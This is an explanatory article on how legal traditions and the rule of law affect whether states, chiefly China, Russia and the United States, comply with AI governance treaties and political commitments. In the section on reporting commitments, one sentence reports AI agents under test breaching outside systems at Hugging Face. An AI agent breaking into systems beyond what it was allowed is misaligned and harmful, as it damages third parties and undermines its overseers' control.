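# Legal traditions and state compliance with AI governance treaties

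## What AI agreements ask of states and what compliance means

An AI governance agreement is a promise between governments about how they, and the companies under their authority, will develop, use or disclose artificial intelligence. The highest-stakes promises concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, train these models on very large clusters of specialised chips. The United States and China have no binding treaty with each other on frontier AI, so there is no record of how well they keep one. Most evidence of how they would behave is by analogy with older fields such as arms control, trade and human rights.

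Much of the debate is about governments that treat law as an instrument of policy. Sceptics, usually thinking of China and Russia, argue that if a ruling party can set aside its own statutes when they become inconvenient, it can do the same with a treaty. Others reply that the United States behaves no differently when its interests are large enough. Judging this dispute requires knowing what governments have promised, in what legal form, and what would count as compliance.

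### Treaties and political commitments

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. An agreement counts as a treaty if the states intended it to create legal obligations, whether they call it a convention, a protocol, a charter or simply an agreement. The standard rules on treaties are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969. Article 26 sets out the rule of *pacta sunt servanda* (Latin for "agreements must be kept"), under which a treaty in force binds its parties and they must perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, a party may not invoke its internal law to justify a failure to perform.

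If a state promises by treaty to admit foreign inspectors to its data centres, but its trade secrets law forbids companies to let them in, the state is in breach and cannot use that law as a defence. The same applies if a court, a legislature or a party committee blocks the visit. Article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a narrow exception where a state's consent to the treaty manifestly violated a fundamental domestic rule on who may conclude treaties. The exception does not cover a government that has since changed its mind. A government therefore has the same formal duty to comply whether or not it stands above its own law.

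International courts can hear a case only if the states concerned have accepted their jurisdiction, and no world police force enforces their judgments. China and Russia are parties to the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The United States signed it in 1970 but never ratified it, although the State Department accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds states because of their settled general practice.

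With most multilateral treaties, a state that signs is only announcing its intention to join. It becomes a party later, when it ratifies the treaty by giving formal consent, usually after its legislature or cabinet has approved the text. Even then, the treaty may not enter into force until a minimum number of states have ratified it. In the meantime, a signatory has only a limited duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. A government reported to have "joined" an AI treaty has often only signed it.

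A political commitment is a promise between governments that is not binding in international law. If one government breaks it, the other has no legal claim, but it can withdraw its own promises or refuse the next deal. Governments often prefer this form because they can conclude it quickly, without a vote in the legislature, and revise it as the technology changes. Confidence-building measures are one type of political commitment. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes them as voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, so that an accident is less likely to escalate.

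Legal form is a poor guide to how demanding an agreement is. Many binding treaties require little beyond "appropriate measures", while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States treated as a political commitment, set numerical limits on enrichment and provided for detailed inspections.

### Compliance and effectiveness

Compliance is conduct that matches what a commitment requires, whatever the reason for it. The political scientist Beth Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, adopts Oran Young's definition, under which a violation occurs when actual behaviour departs significantly from prescribed behaviour. A state therefore complies whether it keeps a promise out of respect for law or because it never wanted to do what the promise forbids.

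Simmons distinguishes compliance from implementation, the adoption of domestic rules meant to bring about compliance. If a government has promised to give other states information about large training runs, a statute requiring companies to report those runs to the government is implementation. Compliance begins when the government passes the information on. A country whose rulers can ignore the statute could adopt it and still not comply. But its rulers might also comply without a statute, by ordering the companies to report, so the country's statutes are weak evidence of whether it complies.

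Scholars use "effectiveness" in more than one way. Simmons uses it to mean an agreement's effect on the underlying problem. States could comply fully with a badly designed pollution treaty while pollution hardly changed. For judging governments, it is more useful to define effectiveness as how much an agreement changes their conduct from what it would otherwise have been. Suppose ten serious AI incidents occur in a country in one year, and its government would have told its rivals about two of them without an agreement. Under an agreement to report every incident, it reports seven. It has broken its promise three times, but the agreement has produced five additional reports. By contrast, a government that never intended to let software launch its nuclear weapons can promise not to and comply perfectly without changing its conduct, though the promise may reassure a rival that was unsure of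 its intentions.

That comparison is the main difficulty in the research because the alternative cannot be observed. States tend to join treaties that they already intended to keep, and this selection effect can make a treaty look powerful when its members would have acted the same way without it. Simmons quotes the realist Hans Morgenthau, who granted that states had scrupulously observed international law in most instances over four hundred years. He attributed this to shared interests and the balance of power, and gave the law itself almost no credit. Simmons also reports the objection of George Downs and his co-authors that agreements requiring something difficult need enforcement. If they are right, a good record on easy promises is weak evidence that states would keep a hard one, such as a limit on training frontier models.

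There is no agreed answer to how often states comply. A compliance rate is the number of promises kept divided by the number of occasions for keeping them, and as Simmons points out, nobody knows how to count the occasions. For example, there is no clear way to count how many times a year a government refrains from handing a nuclear decision to a machine. Counting is easier for what the legal scholar Roger Fisher called second-order compliance, which is obedience to the ruling of a third party such as a World Trade Organization panel. Such a ruling is specific, so one can see whether the state carried it out. The sample is biased, however, because governments that are unwilling to make concessions tend to keep their disputes away from such bodies. The American-Chinese understandings on AI provide for no third party, so they involve only what Fisher called first-order compliance, which is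 compliance with the original promise.

Compliance is also hard to judge because negotiators often write agreements so that several readings are possible, and because states may act slowly or ambiguously on purpose, or try in good faith and fall short. Abram and Antonia Chayes, whose work Simmons discusses, address this by judging conduct against the expectations that generally prevail among the parties. For AI, such expectations hardly exist yet. If an officer has ninety seconds to approve a strike that a machine has recommended, one government may call that human control and another may not, and there is no established practice to settle the disagreement.

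### Three kinds of promise about AI

A **verification commitment** is a promise to let others check one's conduct through inspection, monitoring or technical proof. The usual AI example is a declared training run. In training, a developer passes huge quantities of data through a model, often on thousands of chips for weeks or months, until the model acquires its abilities. A government could declare the site, the number of chips and the planned amount of computation. Inspectors would then check the declaration against the data centre itself, its electricity use or its computer logs. The verification commitment is separate from any limit being checked, so a state could respect a cap on training and still break the commitment by turning inspectors away.

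A **usage commitment** is a promise to use or not use a technology in a stated way. The AI example that governments have taken up is keeping humans in charge of nuclear or other military decisions. Outsiders can read a state's public doctrine, but the relevant conduct takes place inside command systems that no nuclear power shows to its rivals.

A **reporting commitment** is a promise to tell others about activities, stocks or incidents. An AI version would oblige a government to notify another state of a serious incident, such as a system under test breaking into outside computers. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* cites such a case from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A government breaks the commitment by failing to report an incident, but to other states this looks the same as having nothing to report.

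An ambitious agreement would combine several obligations. A cap on training, for example, would need declarations and a way to check them. The government makes each promise, but a private company often owns the machines and knows the facts, so compliance depends partly on how much control a state has over its own firms. A government with few legal restraints may have more control than one whose companies can take it to court.

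### Legal tradition and whether law binds the rulers

Discussions of which governments can keep such promises often confuse legal tradition with the rule of law. A legal tradition is a family of legal systems with shared sources and methods. Common-law systems, which grew out of English law, rely heavily on earlier court decisions, while civil-law systems start from comprehensive codes with roots in Roman law. Islamic law and socialist law are other traditions. The rule of law is a condition in which law also binds those who govern, and independent courts can enforce it. Its opposite here is a policy-first legal system, in which the ruling authority can set law aside or direct it when policy requires.

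Germany, Japan and China show that countries with related legal codes can differ widely in how far the law binds the government. All three have civil-law codes, and German models influenced Japan's and, partly through Japan, China's. A German lawyer would recognise much of the structure of China's 2020 Civil Code. Yet Germany's Federal Constitutional Court can annul an act of parliament, and the government obeys. Japan's Supreme Court has the same power but rarely uses it. Chinese courts cannot strike down a statute, and they work under the leadership of the Communist Party. A study that sorted countries by the ancestry of their codes could put all three in one group, and then it could not show whether a government that is above its own law keeps its treaties.

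*Three Patterns of Law*, published in 1997 by the Italian comparative lawyer Ugo Mattei, offers a more relevant classification. Mattei criticised the older map of legal families as centred on the West and instead classified legal systems by what mainly governs behaviour in a society. Under the rule of professional law, trained lawyers decide disputes by legal argument, largely apart from politics and religion, and the powerful can lose. Under the rule of political law, that separation has not taken hold, and the current government's aims can determine the result. Mattei associated this pattern with many developing countries and with states in transition from communism. Under the rule of traditional law, religion or a philosophy of duty and social rank mainly keeps order, and formal legal institutions matter less.

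A policy-first legal system is close to Mattei's political law. Mattei thought that every country contains all three of his patterns, and he classified each country by the one that dominates, which may change over time. The dominant pattern may also vary between fields within one country. American courts, for example, firmly restrain the executive in many domestic matters but often defer to it in foreign affairs, the field to which an AI treaty would belong. Mattei's scheme describes domestic legal order, and whether it predicts anything about treaties is an empirical question.

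### The AI commitments that exist by late 2026

Governments have produced a good many texts on AI, with very different legal weight.

| Instrument | Legal status | Kind of commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Political commitment | General principles |
| Council of Europe convention on AI, September 2024 | Treaty, binding on states that ratify it once it is in force | Mostly duties to protect rights at home, with periodic reports |
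| US-China understanding on nuclear decisions, November 2024 | Political commitment | Usage |
| Agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | Treaty; China ratified in November 2026 | Membership and cooperation |
| Call for control of frontier AI by 22 leaders, September 2026 | Non-binding appeal | Proposes verification and reporting |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Political commitment | Reporting, in outline |

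The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius (Council of Europe, 2024). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council members. Britain, the European Union and the United States were early signatories (Daily Sabah, *UK, EU, US ink 1st international treaty on artificial intelligence*). The convention mainly protects people affected by AI systems, and it lets each party choose between legislative, administrative and other measures. It does not cover national defence. A state could therefore ratify it and comply fully without making any commitment on weapons or inspections of training runs.

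China first proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan were among the countries that signed its founding treaty in Shanghai on 16 July. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress (2026) ratified the treaty on 6 November. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify it and that the number of founding members had grown to 38, according to Yicai's *Foreign Ministry: China First to Ratify* (2026).

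Russia accepted the agreement by a different route, through a government resolution signed by its prime minister. Vesti.ru's *Agreement on Creating the World AI Cooperation Organization Accepted* says the foreign ministry must now notify China, which keeps the official record of who has joined. Klerk.ru's *Russia Became a Co-founder of the World AI Cooperation Organization* says the agreement takes effect on 26 November 2026, but it gives the same date for the Russian resolution, so the date may apply to Russia alone. The tasks described in the Chinese and Russian accounts are exchanging technology and experience, conducting joint research, coordinating national strategies and helping poorer countries. None of these would require a member to open a data centre to inspectors or stop a training run, so the treaty, though binding, would be easy to comply with as far as its reported tasks go.

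The United States and China have made only political commitments to each other on AI. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 the Chinese government stated more broadly that AI must remain under human control. The American account of the same visit announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with an exchange due by November, and a channel for communication about incidents. The two governments issued separate accounts, and the passages that Lonergan quotes from them do not match. The Chinese text describes the two countries as able to "continue their dialogue", while the American text describes them as establishing something new. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents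 would call for use of the channel. It would be difficult even to accuse either side of a breach. Lonergan finds no enforcement or verification mechanism in these commitments and concludes that they are not arms control.

Official speeches carry even less weight. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, collects nearly a decade of Chinese statements in favour of international cooperation. They include Xi's call in July 2026 for measures to prevent a loss of control over AI, and Premier Li Qiang's wish for a global governance framework "as soon as possible". The memo also lists the Bletchley Declaration, in which China, the United States and other countries endorsed safe and human-centric AI. Such statements are some evidence of what Beijing might agree to, but they are not specific enough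 about conduct for any state to comply with or violate them.

The most direct reference to verification comes from governments that mostly have no frontier developers of their own. On 21 September 2026 the President of the Republic of Finland (2026) published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which he had launched with Norway's prime minister. It was signed by 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the European Union. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that would set standards and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the appeal is not binding and establishes no agency,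 and that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. The Tribune paraphrased the proposal as a body that could "verify compliance". The leaders' own phrase, "enable verification", is weaker, because an institution could do that by developing inspection methods and training experts while leaving states to check one another.

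## The view that a government above its own law cannot bind itself

A government that signs an AI agreement makes a promise about its conduct years later, when its interests may have changed. Suppose China and the United States agree to cap the size of training runs. Both may find the cap easy to respect in the first year. By the fourth, one of them may believe that a single larger run would give it a lead in cyber operations that its rival could not close. Keeping the promise would then mean giving up that lead, and the other government will want to know before signing what would happen then.

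Where law binds the rulers, several groups can make breaking a treaty difficult or damaging for the government. A court may enforce the statute that implements the treaty, legislators may hold hearings or withhold money, newspapers may print what an official has leaked, and civil servants may refuse an unlawful order. A ruler who can set law aside can override or silence most of these people. Other governments foresee this and trust the ruler's promise less, even if it is sincere. They demand more inspections, offer less in return or decline to sign. The ruler cannot make a credible commitment, which is a promise that others believe because breaking it would harm the promiser more than keeping it.

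### From royal debts to treaties

The best-known version of this argument is about English public borrowing. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, asked why lenders trusted the English state much more after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. The early Stuart kings had borrowed mostly under threat. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. At the end of the year he paid the interest, kept the principal and made the lenders renew the loan. The Crown then paid no interest for several years, cut the rate to 8 per cent in 1624 and repaid the principal only in 1628.

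A king who cheats his lenders risks losing future loans, which ought to restrain him. North and Weingast accept that it often does, but they argue that reputation fails when a ruler cares mainly about the present, as in a war that threatens the throne. A simple model makes the reasoning explicit. Let G be the one-time gain from breaking a promise and B the yearly benefit of being trusted. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that the ruler gives to next year relative to this one. If a breach ends all trust, the ruler does better by keeping the promise when

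G ≤ δB / (1 − δ)

If G is 10, B is 2 and δ is 0.9, future trust is worth 18, which is more than G, so the ruler keeps the promise. In a crisis that lowers δ to 0.7, future trust is worth only about 4.7, and the ruler breaks it. If courts, legislators and the press can add a penalty of 6 to any breach, the total loss from a breach in the crisis rises to about 10.7, and the ruler still keeps the promise.

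North and Weingast argue that England acquired restraints of this kind after 1688. The Crown now needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and Parliament represented the people with money to lend. The king could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each long-term loan, and from 1694 the new Bank of England managed the government's borrowing, which made it hard for the government to default on an old loan and still get a new one. The Crown also knew that its opponents had removed two kings. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, while the rate on long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to 3 per cent in the 1730s. The Crown could borrow enough to fight France because it had given up the power to default at will.

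Economic historians dispute this account. Sussman and Yafeh (2004), in a paper also called *Constitutions and Commitment*, found that the risk premium on British debt stayed high and even rose in the decades after the revolution, and that interest rates fluctuated with wars and political instability for much of the eighteenth century. Other critics place the important reforms before 1688. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, replied that the revolution did have a revolutionary impact, but through a different set of reforms. If Sussman and Yafeh are right, a government that accepts real restraints may still wait decades before others believe in them.

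A treaty also differs from a loan in that English lenders had representatives in Parliament who could veto a default, whereas a foreign government has no seats in its partner's legislature. The argument therefore applies to treaties only if someone inside the country wants the treaty kept and has the power to insist on it. *Domestic institutions and the credibility of international commitment* (1993) compared Japan and the United States and made this case for trade and security regimes, arguing that domestic constraints may hold leaders to their commitments even when international circumstances do not, and that domestic politics affect how well other countries can monitor them.

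Gaubatz (1996), in *Democratic states and commitment in international relations*, challenged the old belief that democracies make poor partners because voters change their minds. He argued that liberal values and institutions should help commitments last, and found that alliances between democracies had outlasted others. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks, because an alliance can last without its members coming to each other's aid. Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, suggested that democracies may form lasting alliances because their informal assurances are less reliable, so they benefit most from a formal pledge.

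In *International Law in a World of Liberal States* (1995), the international lawyer Anne-Marie Slaughter treated liberal states as collections of courts, legislatures and ministries that deal directly with their counterparts abroad. If she is right, a treaty does not depend on one leader's word, because a judge or regulator may keep applying it after the leader loses interest. Lipson argued in *Reliable Partners* (2003) that democratic leaders find it hard to bluff or deceive because outsiders can watch their country's politics. This weakens them in bargaining but makes their promises easier to believe. Lipson also pointed to constitutional rules, independent officials and the political cost of abandoning a public promise, which political scientists call an audience cost.

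These writers discussed democracies or liberal states, whereas the view examined here depends on whether law binds the rulers. The two conditions usually occur together, but colonial Hong Kong had independent courts without an elected government. An elected leader who controls the courts and the press would also be free of many of the restraints Lipson describes.

### Party, law and treaties in China

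Chinese leaders do not describe themselves as above the law. At the 2017 Party congress, Xi Jinping said that no organisation or individual had the power to overstep the constitution or the law. Yet he has ruled out copying Western constitutionalism, separation of powers and judicial independence. Rudolf (2023) reconciled the two positions in *Written Testimony Before the US-China Economic and Security Commission*. In the Marxist tradition, law is an instrument for reaching the Party's goals, and the Party claims sole authority to interpret the will of the people in whose name the law is made. China has neither an independent judiciary nor a procedure for individuals to bring constitutional complaints.

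Pieke, Sprick and Ahl (2026) describe in *China's Foreign-related Rule of Law* how the Chinese Communist Party stands above the law in practice. Party committees draft bills and steer them through the legislature, and the Party's political and legal commissions direct the courts, prosecutors and police. The Party also has its own rules, many of them secret, which bind its organisations and members on terms it sets. A county official can lose a lawsuit or face Party discipline, but no outside body can hold the central leadership to the law or the Party's rules.

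Treaty-making follows the same pattern. The State Council, China's cabinet, concludes treaties, and the president ratifies or abrogates them on the decision of the legislature's Standing Committee, according to the constitutional provisions in the NUS Centre for International Law's *Compilation of provisions on treaty practice* (2012). The *Law of the People's Republic of China on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties* (1990) requires China to follow the same procedure to withdraw from a treaty as to conclude it. On paper, the executive could not withdraw from a ratified AI treaty on its own.

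*Chinese Foreign Relations Law* (Cai 2017) gives reasons to doubt that this would be much of a restraint. The Party controls the legislature, the executive and the courts, and the executive often acts without meaningful checks. The State Council has approved many tax and investment agreements itself, although Cai thinks they were important enough to need the Standing Committee's decision. From October 1987 to December 1990, China concluded and ratified treaties with no procedural law in force. Cai quotes Deng Xiaoping's praise of a system in which a decision by the central leadership "is promptly implemented without interference from any other quarters", but a treaty partner might want other institutions to be able to interfere.

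China's constitution has no general rule on whether a treaty or a statute prevails when they conflict. Some statutes give treaties priority in their own fields, and others do not address the matter. Article 30 of *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China* (Xinhua, 2023) commits the state to fulfil treaty obligations in good faith, but also provides that treaties shall not contravene the constitution. Mo (2025), in a work of the same title, calls this the first explicit statement in Chinese statute law of how treaties rank against the constitution. Since 2018 the main text of the constitution has named Party leadership as the defining feature of Chinese socialism, so a treaty that gave a foreign body authority over the Party could face a constitutional objection.

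Article 31 of the same law matters more for AI. It requires the state to implement its treaties, but says this "shall not undermine the sovereignty of the State, national security and public interests". Pieke and colleagues say this comes close to a blanket exemption from upholding any treaty, and consider it highly problematic under the Vienna Convention. Like any internal law, it would give China no defence against another state. Inside China, however, a security ministry could cite Article 31 to turn inspectors away from a data centre, and the inspectors' government could hardly expect a Chinese court to overrule the ministry. Many treaties contain security exceptions, but their parties negotiate them in advance, whereas Article 31 applies to every treaty and the Chinese authorities decide what it covers.

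The Foreign Relations Law is part of a programme called the "foreign-related rule of law", which extends China's legal system to matters involving foreigners and Chinese interests abroad. Xi first used the term in 2019. Pieke and colleagues count more than 50 laws and regulations on such matters, including export controls, data and sanctions. Chinese officials present the programme partly as a response to the reach of American law, and describe it as a legal "sword and shield". Katherine Wilhelm of the U.S.-Asia Law Institute, in *Summitry and Lawfare* (2026), says the programme has little to do with using law to constrain power. She notes that Xi could always have cut off exports of critical minerals without a statute, but that law helps officials coordinate, creates predictability and makes threats more credible.

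A government needs different kinds of law to make its threats and its promises credible. A statute that creates a licensing office and penalties for exporters makes a threat to stop exports more believable, because officials are ready to carry it out. A promise to keep exports flowing would be more believable if exporters could sue the government for stopping them. Article 33 of the Foreign Relations Law does the opposite for countermeasures against foreign states, making the government's decisions on them final. The programme therefore shows that Beijing takes law seriously as a tool, which is compatible with the sceptics' view.

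### Russia and the decisions of international bodies

Russia's 1993 constitution looks more favourable to treaties than China's. Under Article 15, treaties are part of the Russian legal system and prevail over conflicting ordinary statutes, though not over the constitution. American law gives treaties less weight, since a later act of Congress can override a treaty in domestic courts.

In July 2015 Russia's Constitutional Court held that Russia must normally carry out judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which then bound it. But if a judgment read the European Convention on Human Rights in a way that conflicted with the Russian constitution, Russia could decline in exceptional cases where it had no other way to avoid violating basic constitutional principles. The Constitutional Court relied partly on the narrow exception in Article 46 of the Vienna Convention. That exception fits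 the case poorly, because it concerns who may conclude treaties, and nobody claimed that the wrong officials had joined the human rights convention on Russia's behalf. A statute of December 2015 then gave the Constitutional Court power to declare international human rights rulings impossible to execute. In 2017 the court used this power against an award of about €1.9 billion to the former shareholders of the oil company Yukos.

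The 2020 constitutional amendments widened the rule and gave it a firmer legal basis. Under the new Article 79, Russia does not carry out decisions of interstate bodies that interpret a treaty in a way that conflicts with the Russian constitution. The amendments also allow the upper house to dismiss Constitutional Court judges on the president's proposal. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, objected to the new Article 79 before it took effect.

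Courts in states whose governments are bound by law have also claimed the power to reject international rulings. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reserves the right to protect basic constitutional principles against such rulings, and in 2014 Italy's Constitutional Court refused to give effect to part of a judgment of the International Court of Justice. The wording of the Russian rule therefore matters less than the independence of the judges who apply it. A German court can use such a reservation against its government's wishes, or refuse to use it when the government wants an excuse not to comply, while Russian judges whom the president can have removed would find it hard to do either.

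The amendments would matter most for an AI treaty that created an institution with power to issue findings or orders. If that institution ruled that a Russian laboratory had exceeded an agreed limit, Russia would already have a domestic procedure for refusing to carry out the ruling. The refusal would still breach international law. The procedure would matter much less under a two-state agreement on reciprocal visits, with no institution above the parties to issue rulings.

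### Regulators and hidden breaches in AI

An AI treaty would depend on officials who collect information from companies and tell them what they may do. In China, the main regulator of AI services offered to the public is the Cyberspace Administration, which is also the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The Foreign Relations Law also puts a "central leading body", in practice a Party commission, in charge of foreign policy and of supervising how others carry it out. The regulator enforcing a training cap would therefore answer to the leadership that was deciding whether to keep the cap.

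If that leadership decided to exceed the cap, it could tell the regulator to approve the run and the company to proceed. Neither could turn to an independent court. An American president who wanted to do the same might face a statute that only Congress could change, officials with some protection against dismissal, and lawsuits. Those obstacles would exist only if Congress had written the treaty's limits into law, and they would be weaker for a classified military project than for a commercial one.

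A secret breach is even harder for the other side to deal with. Inspectors can compare a declared data centre with its declaration, but other states may learn of an undeclared site only if an engineer, contractor or official talks. China's Counter-Espionage Law, which the legislature broadened in 2023, covers documents and data relating to national security, so an engineer who described a hidden training run to a foreign journalist would risk prosecution. Chinese newspapers could publish the story only if the Party tolerated it. By contrast, a California statute of 2025 protects employees of frontier AI developers who report certain catastrophic risks, and American newspapers regularly print classified information.

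This difference would matter least for declared sites under regular inspection and most for undeclared sites, military use and incidents that a government has failed to report. It is also a difference of degree. The American government collected its citizens' telephone records in bulk for years before a contractor, Edward Snowden, disclosed the programme in 2013, and Snowden went to Russia to avoid prosecution.

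After 1688, the people with money wanted the English government to keep its promise because they were its creditors. The parallel with AI is weaker because the richest parties with an interest in a cap on training would be AI companies that might profit from a larger run. In a law-bound state, independent institutions would make a secret order from the president harder to carry out, but these companies and other domestic opponents of the treaty could use the courts and the legislature to attack the cap.

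### Routine law and good faith

Defenders of Chinese law can point out that it often works predictably. Courts handle many ordinary contract and property disputes, and parties of similar standing may well receive fair treatment. Lawsuits against local governments rose sharply after a 2015 reform made cases easier to register. Pieke and colleagues report that Chinese judges are willing to apply treaty provisions. If a foreign exporter sues over a shipment, a treaty may govern the case exactly as it would elsewhere.

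Sceptics reply that the leadership has no stake in the shipment. In *The Dual State* (1941), the German lawyer Ernst Fraenkel described how the Nazi regime kept ordinary courts running for commerce while the rulers acted without legal limits on any question they considered political. Scholars have since applied the idea to other authoritarian governments, including China's, without implying that the regimes are otherwise alike. During the zero-COVID policy, Chinese authorities closed businesses and confined people to their homes, and the courts stayed largely silent. A limit on frontier training or military AI would almost certainly count as political in Fraenkel's sense. But an AI agreement might also contain duties that no leader cares much about, such as filing technical reports in a standard format. Officials could carry these out as reliably as they apply a sales treaty, so the defenders'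 evidence has some force for such routine duties.

Another objection is that a ruler whom no court can restrain at home may still keep promises abroad. Foreign governments can retaliate against a one-party state, cancel their side of a bargain or refuse the next one as easily as they can with a democracy. *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* (Nieman and Gibler 2023) attributes the reliability of alliances to geopolitical context and states' opportunities to break their word, rather than to shared values. Subordinate courts in China and Russia therefore do not prove that either government signs treaties in bad faith.

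The credible-commitment argument applies even to a leader who signs in good faith, because he cannot guarantee what he or his successor will want in ten years. In 2018 China's legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency by 2,958 votes to two, and Russia's 2020 amendments allowed Vladimir Putin to run again despite the limit then in force. In each case, the government set aside a rule meant to restrain the ruler when it became inconvenient. This is a reason to trust such a government's promises less, though it does not establish how much less.

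North and Weingast's own examples suggest that how reliably such a government keeps its commitments would vary with circumstances. Medieval rulers had few legal restraints, yet they mostly honoured their debts because they needed to borrow again. Several major repudiations came when a ruler found a second, more plentiful source of money. Edward I of England, for instance, confiscated the wealth of Jewish lenders once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale. By the same reasoning, China might respect a training cap while it depended on imported chips that other states could withhold, but might become less reliable once its own factories could replace them.

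## The view that compliance grows out of institutions and legal culture

The credible-commitment argument treats a breach as a ruler's deliberate choice, but many international lawyers think most breaches have other causes. Officials may read a treaty in a way its drafters did not expect, lack the staff and money to carry it out, or work in ministries that have not turned it into daily procedure. On this view, compliance depends more on what officials believe and are able to do than on whether a judge can overrule their leader.

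### Unclear text, weak capacity and slow change

The best-known version of this view comes from Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*. They assume that states tend to keep their treaties. Nobody can prove this, but they find it a more useful starting point for improving compliance than the assumption that states keep treaties only when doing so serves their interests.

It is plausible that governments comply with treaties by default. Making decisions takes time and effort, so a ministry does not weigh the advantages and disadvantages of every treaty each week. It follows the rule until there is convincing evidence that circumstances have changed. Officials who dislike a treaty usually argue about what its words require, because an open proposal to violate it would be hard to justify. Many of them also helped negotiate the text, so it already reflects some of their concerns.

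Chayes and Chayes trace most apparent breaches to unclear text, weak capacity and the time that large changes take. One of their examples of unclear text is the ban on import quotas in international trade rules. When American steelmakers wanted protection from Japanese competition, the Nixon administration imposed no quota, and Japanese producers "voluntarily" limited their sales instead. It was debatable whether this broke the rules. A company might similarly respond to a cap on the size of any single AI training run by dividing the work into two runs, each below the limit.

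Capacity matters most when a government has promised something about other people's conduct. Any state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because only states test them. But a government that promises to cut pollution must write regulations, hire inspectors and change what private firms do. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, only about half its members had fully met the requirement to report annual consumption. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the data without help. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches resembles a promise not to test nuclear weapons, while a promise to report large AI training runs is closer to the Montreal Protocol.

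Treaties also often give states years to adjust. The 1991 START treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, for instance, spread its reductions over seven years. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so a typical transition period could outlast the systems the negotiators had in mind.

Chayes and Chayes regard these explanations as legal defences, which a state may plead only in good faith. If the other parties accept the plea, there is strictly speaking no violation. Scholars call this approach managerial because it relies mainly on clearer rules, technical help and continued negotiation, and less on punishment. Critics reply that states comply readily with treaties that require little of them.

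The managerial theory requires a bureaucracy that follows rules, but not independent courts. Chayes and Chayes say that the rule of law strengthens the habit of compliance in Western countries, but they doubt that democracies are more law-abiding. They also suggest that Soviet officials prepared for arms control talks in much the same way as American ones, though their work was more compartmentalized. This is evidence about how Moscow negotiated, not how it behaved afterwards. In a policy-first system, officials may follow a treaty by routine until the leadership tells them to stop. Subordinates who want to break the rule have to persuade others, but the leader hardly has to.

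The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme after joining the treaty that banned such weapons, as Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Thousands of Soviet scientists and officials worked on it, and by following routine they took part in the breach. Chayes and Chayes wrote that the Soviet violations Washington alleged each year were all contestable except for a radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, but those allegations included the weapons programme.

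### Legitimacy and the adoption of rules at home

Thomas Franck, an American international lawyer writing in the late 1980s, asked why states obey rules that nobody enforces. His answer was legitimacy: governments feel a pull towards compliance when they believe that a rule came from a proper process. Franck named four properties that strengthen this pull:

- **Determinacy:** the rule is clear enough for states to know what it requires.
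- **Symbolic validation:** it carries recognised signs of authority, such as formal ratification.
- **Coherence:** it treats like cases alike.
- **Adherence:** it fits the system's higher rules about how states make law.

A training cap that exempted the countries already above it would be weak on coherence. States without nuclear weapons have long objected to the Non-Proliferation Treaty on similar grounds, because it lets five countries keep theirs.

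Franck also saw that clear rules have drawbacks. A duty to declare every training run above a fixed amount of computation leaves little room for dispute, but it covers harmless runs and misses dangerous systems that need less computation. Franck called simple rules of this sort "idiot rules". A duty to declare any run likely to produce dangerous abilities would fit its purpose better, but it would be one of his "sophist rules", which work only if the parties trust someone to interpret them.

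Legitimacy can influence a government that no court restrains, because it works through the beliefs of leaders and officials. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative says that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their social system. Franck's theory would therefore predict better Chinese compliance with rules that Beijing helped to write than with an American text that it was only asked to sign. Yet China helped negotiate the UN law of the sea convention and still rejected a tribunal's 2016 ruling under it on the South China Sea, saying that the tribunal had no jurisdiction.

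Harold Koh, another American international lawyer, thought such theories did not adequately explain how an international rule enters a country's own system. In *Why Do Nations Obey International Law?* (1997), he described a "transnational legal process" in which someone challenges a government's conduct, the dispute produces an interpretation of the rule, and the country absorbs that interpretation. Legislators or courts may write it into domestic law, leaders may adopt it as policy, or the public may come to take it for granted. Later officials then follow the rule by default.

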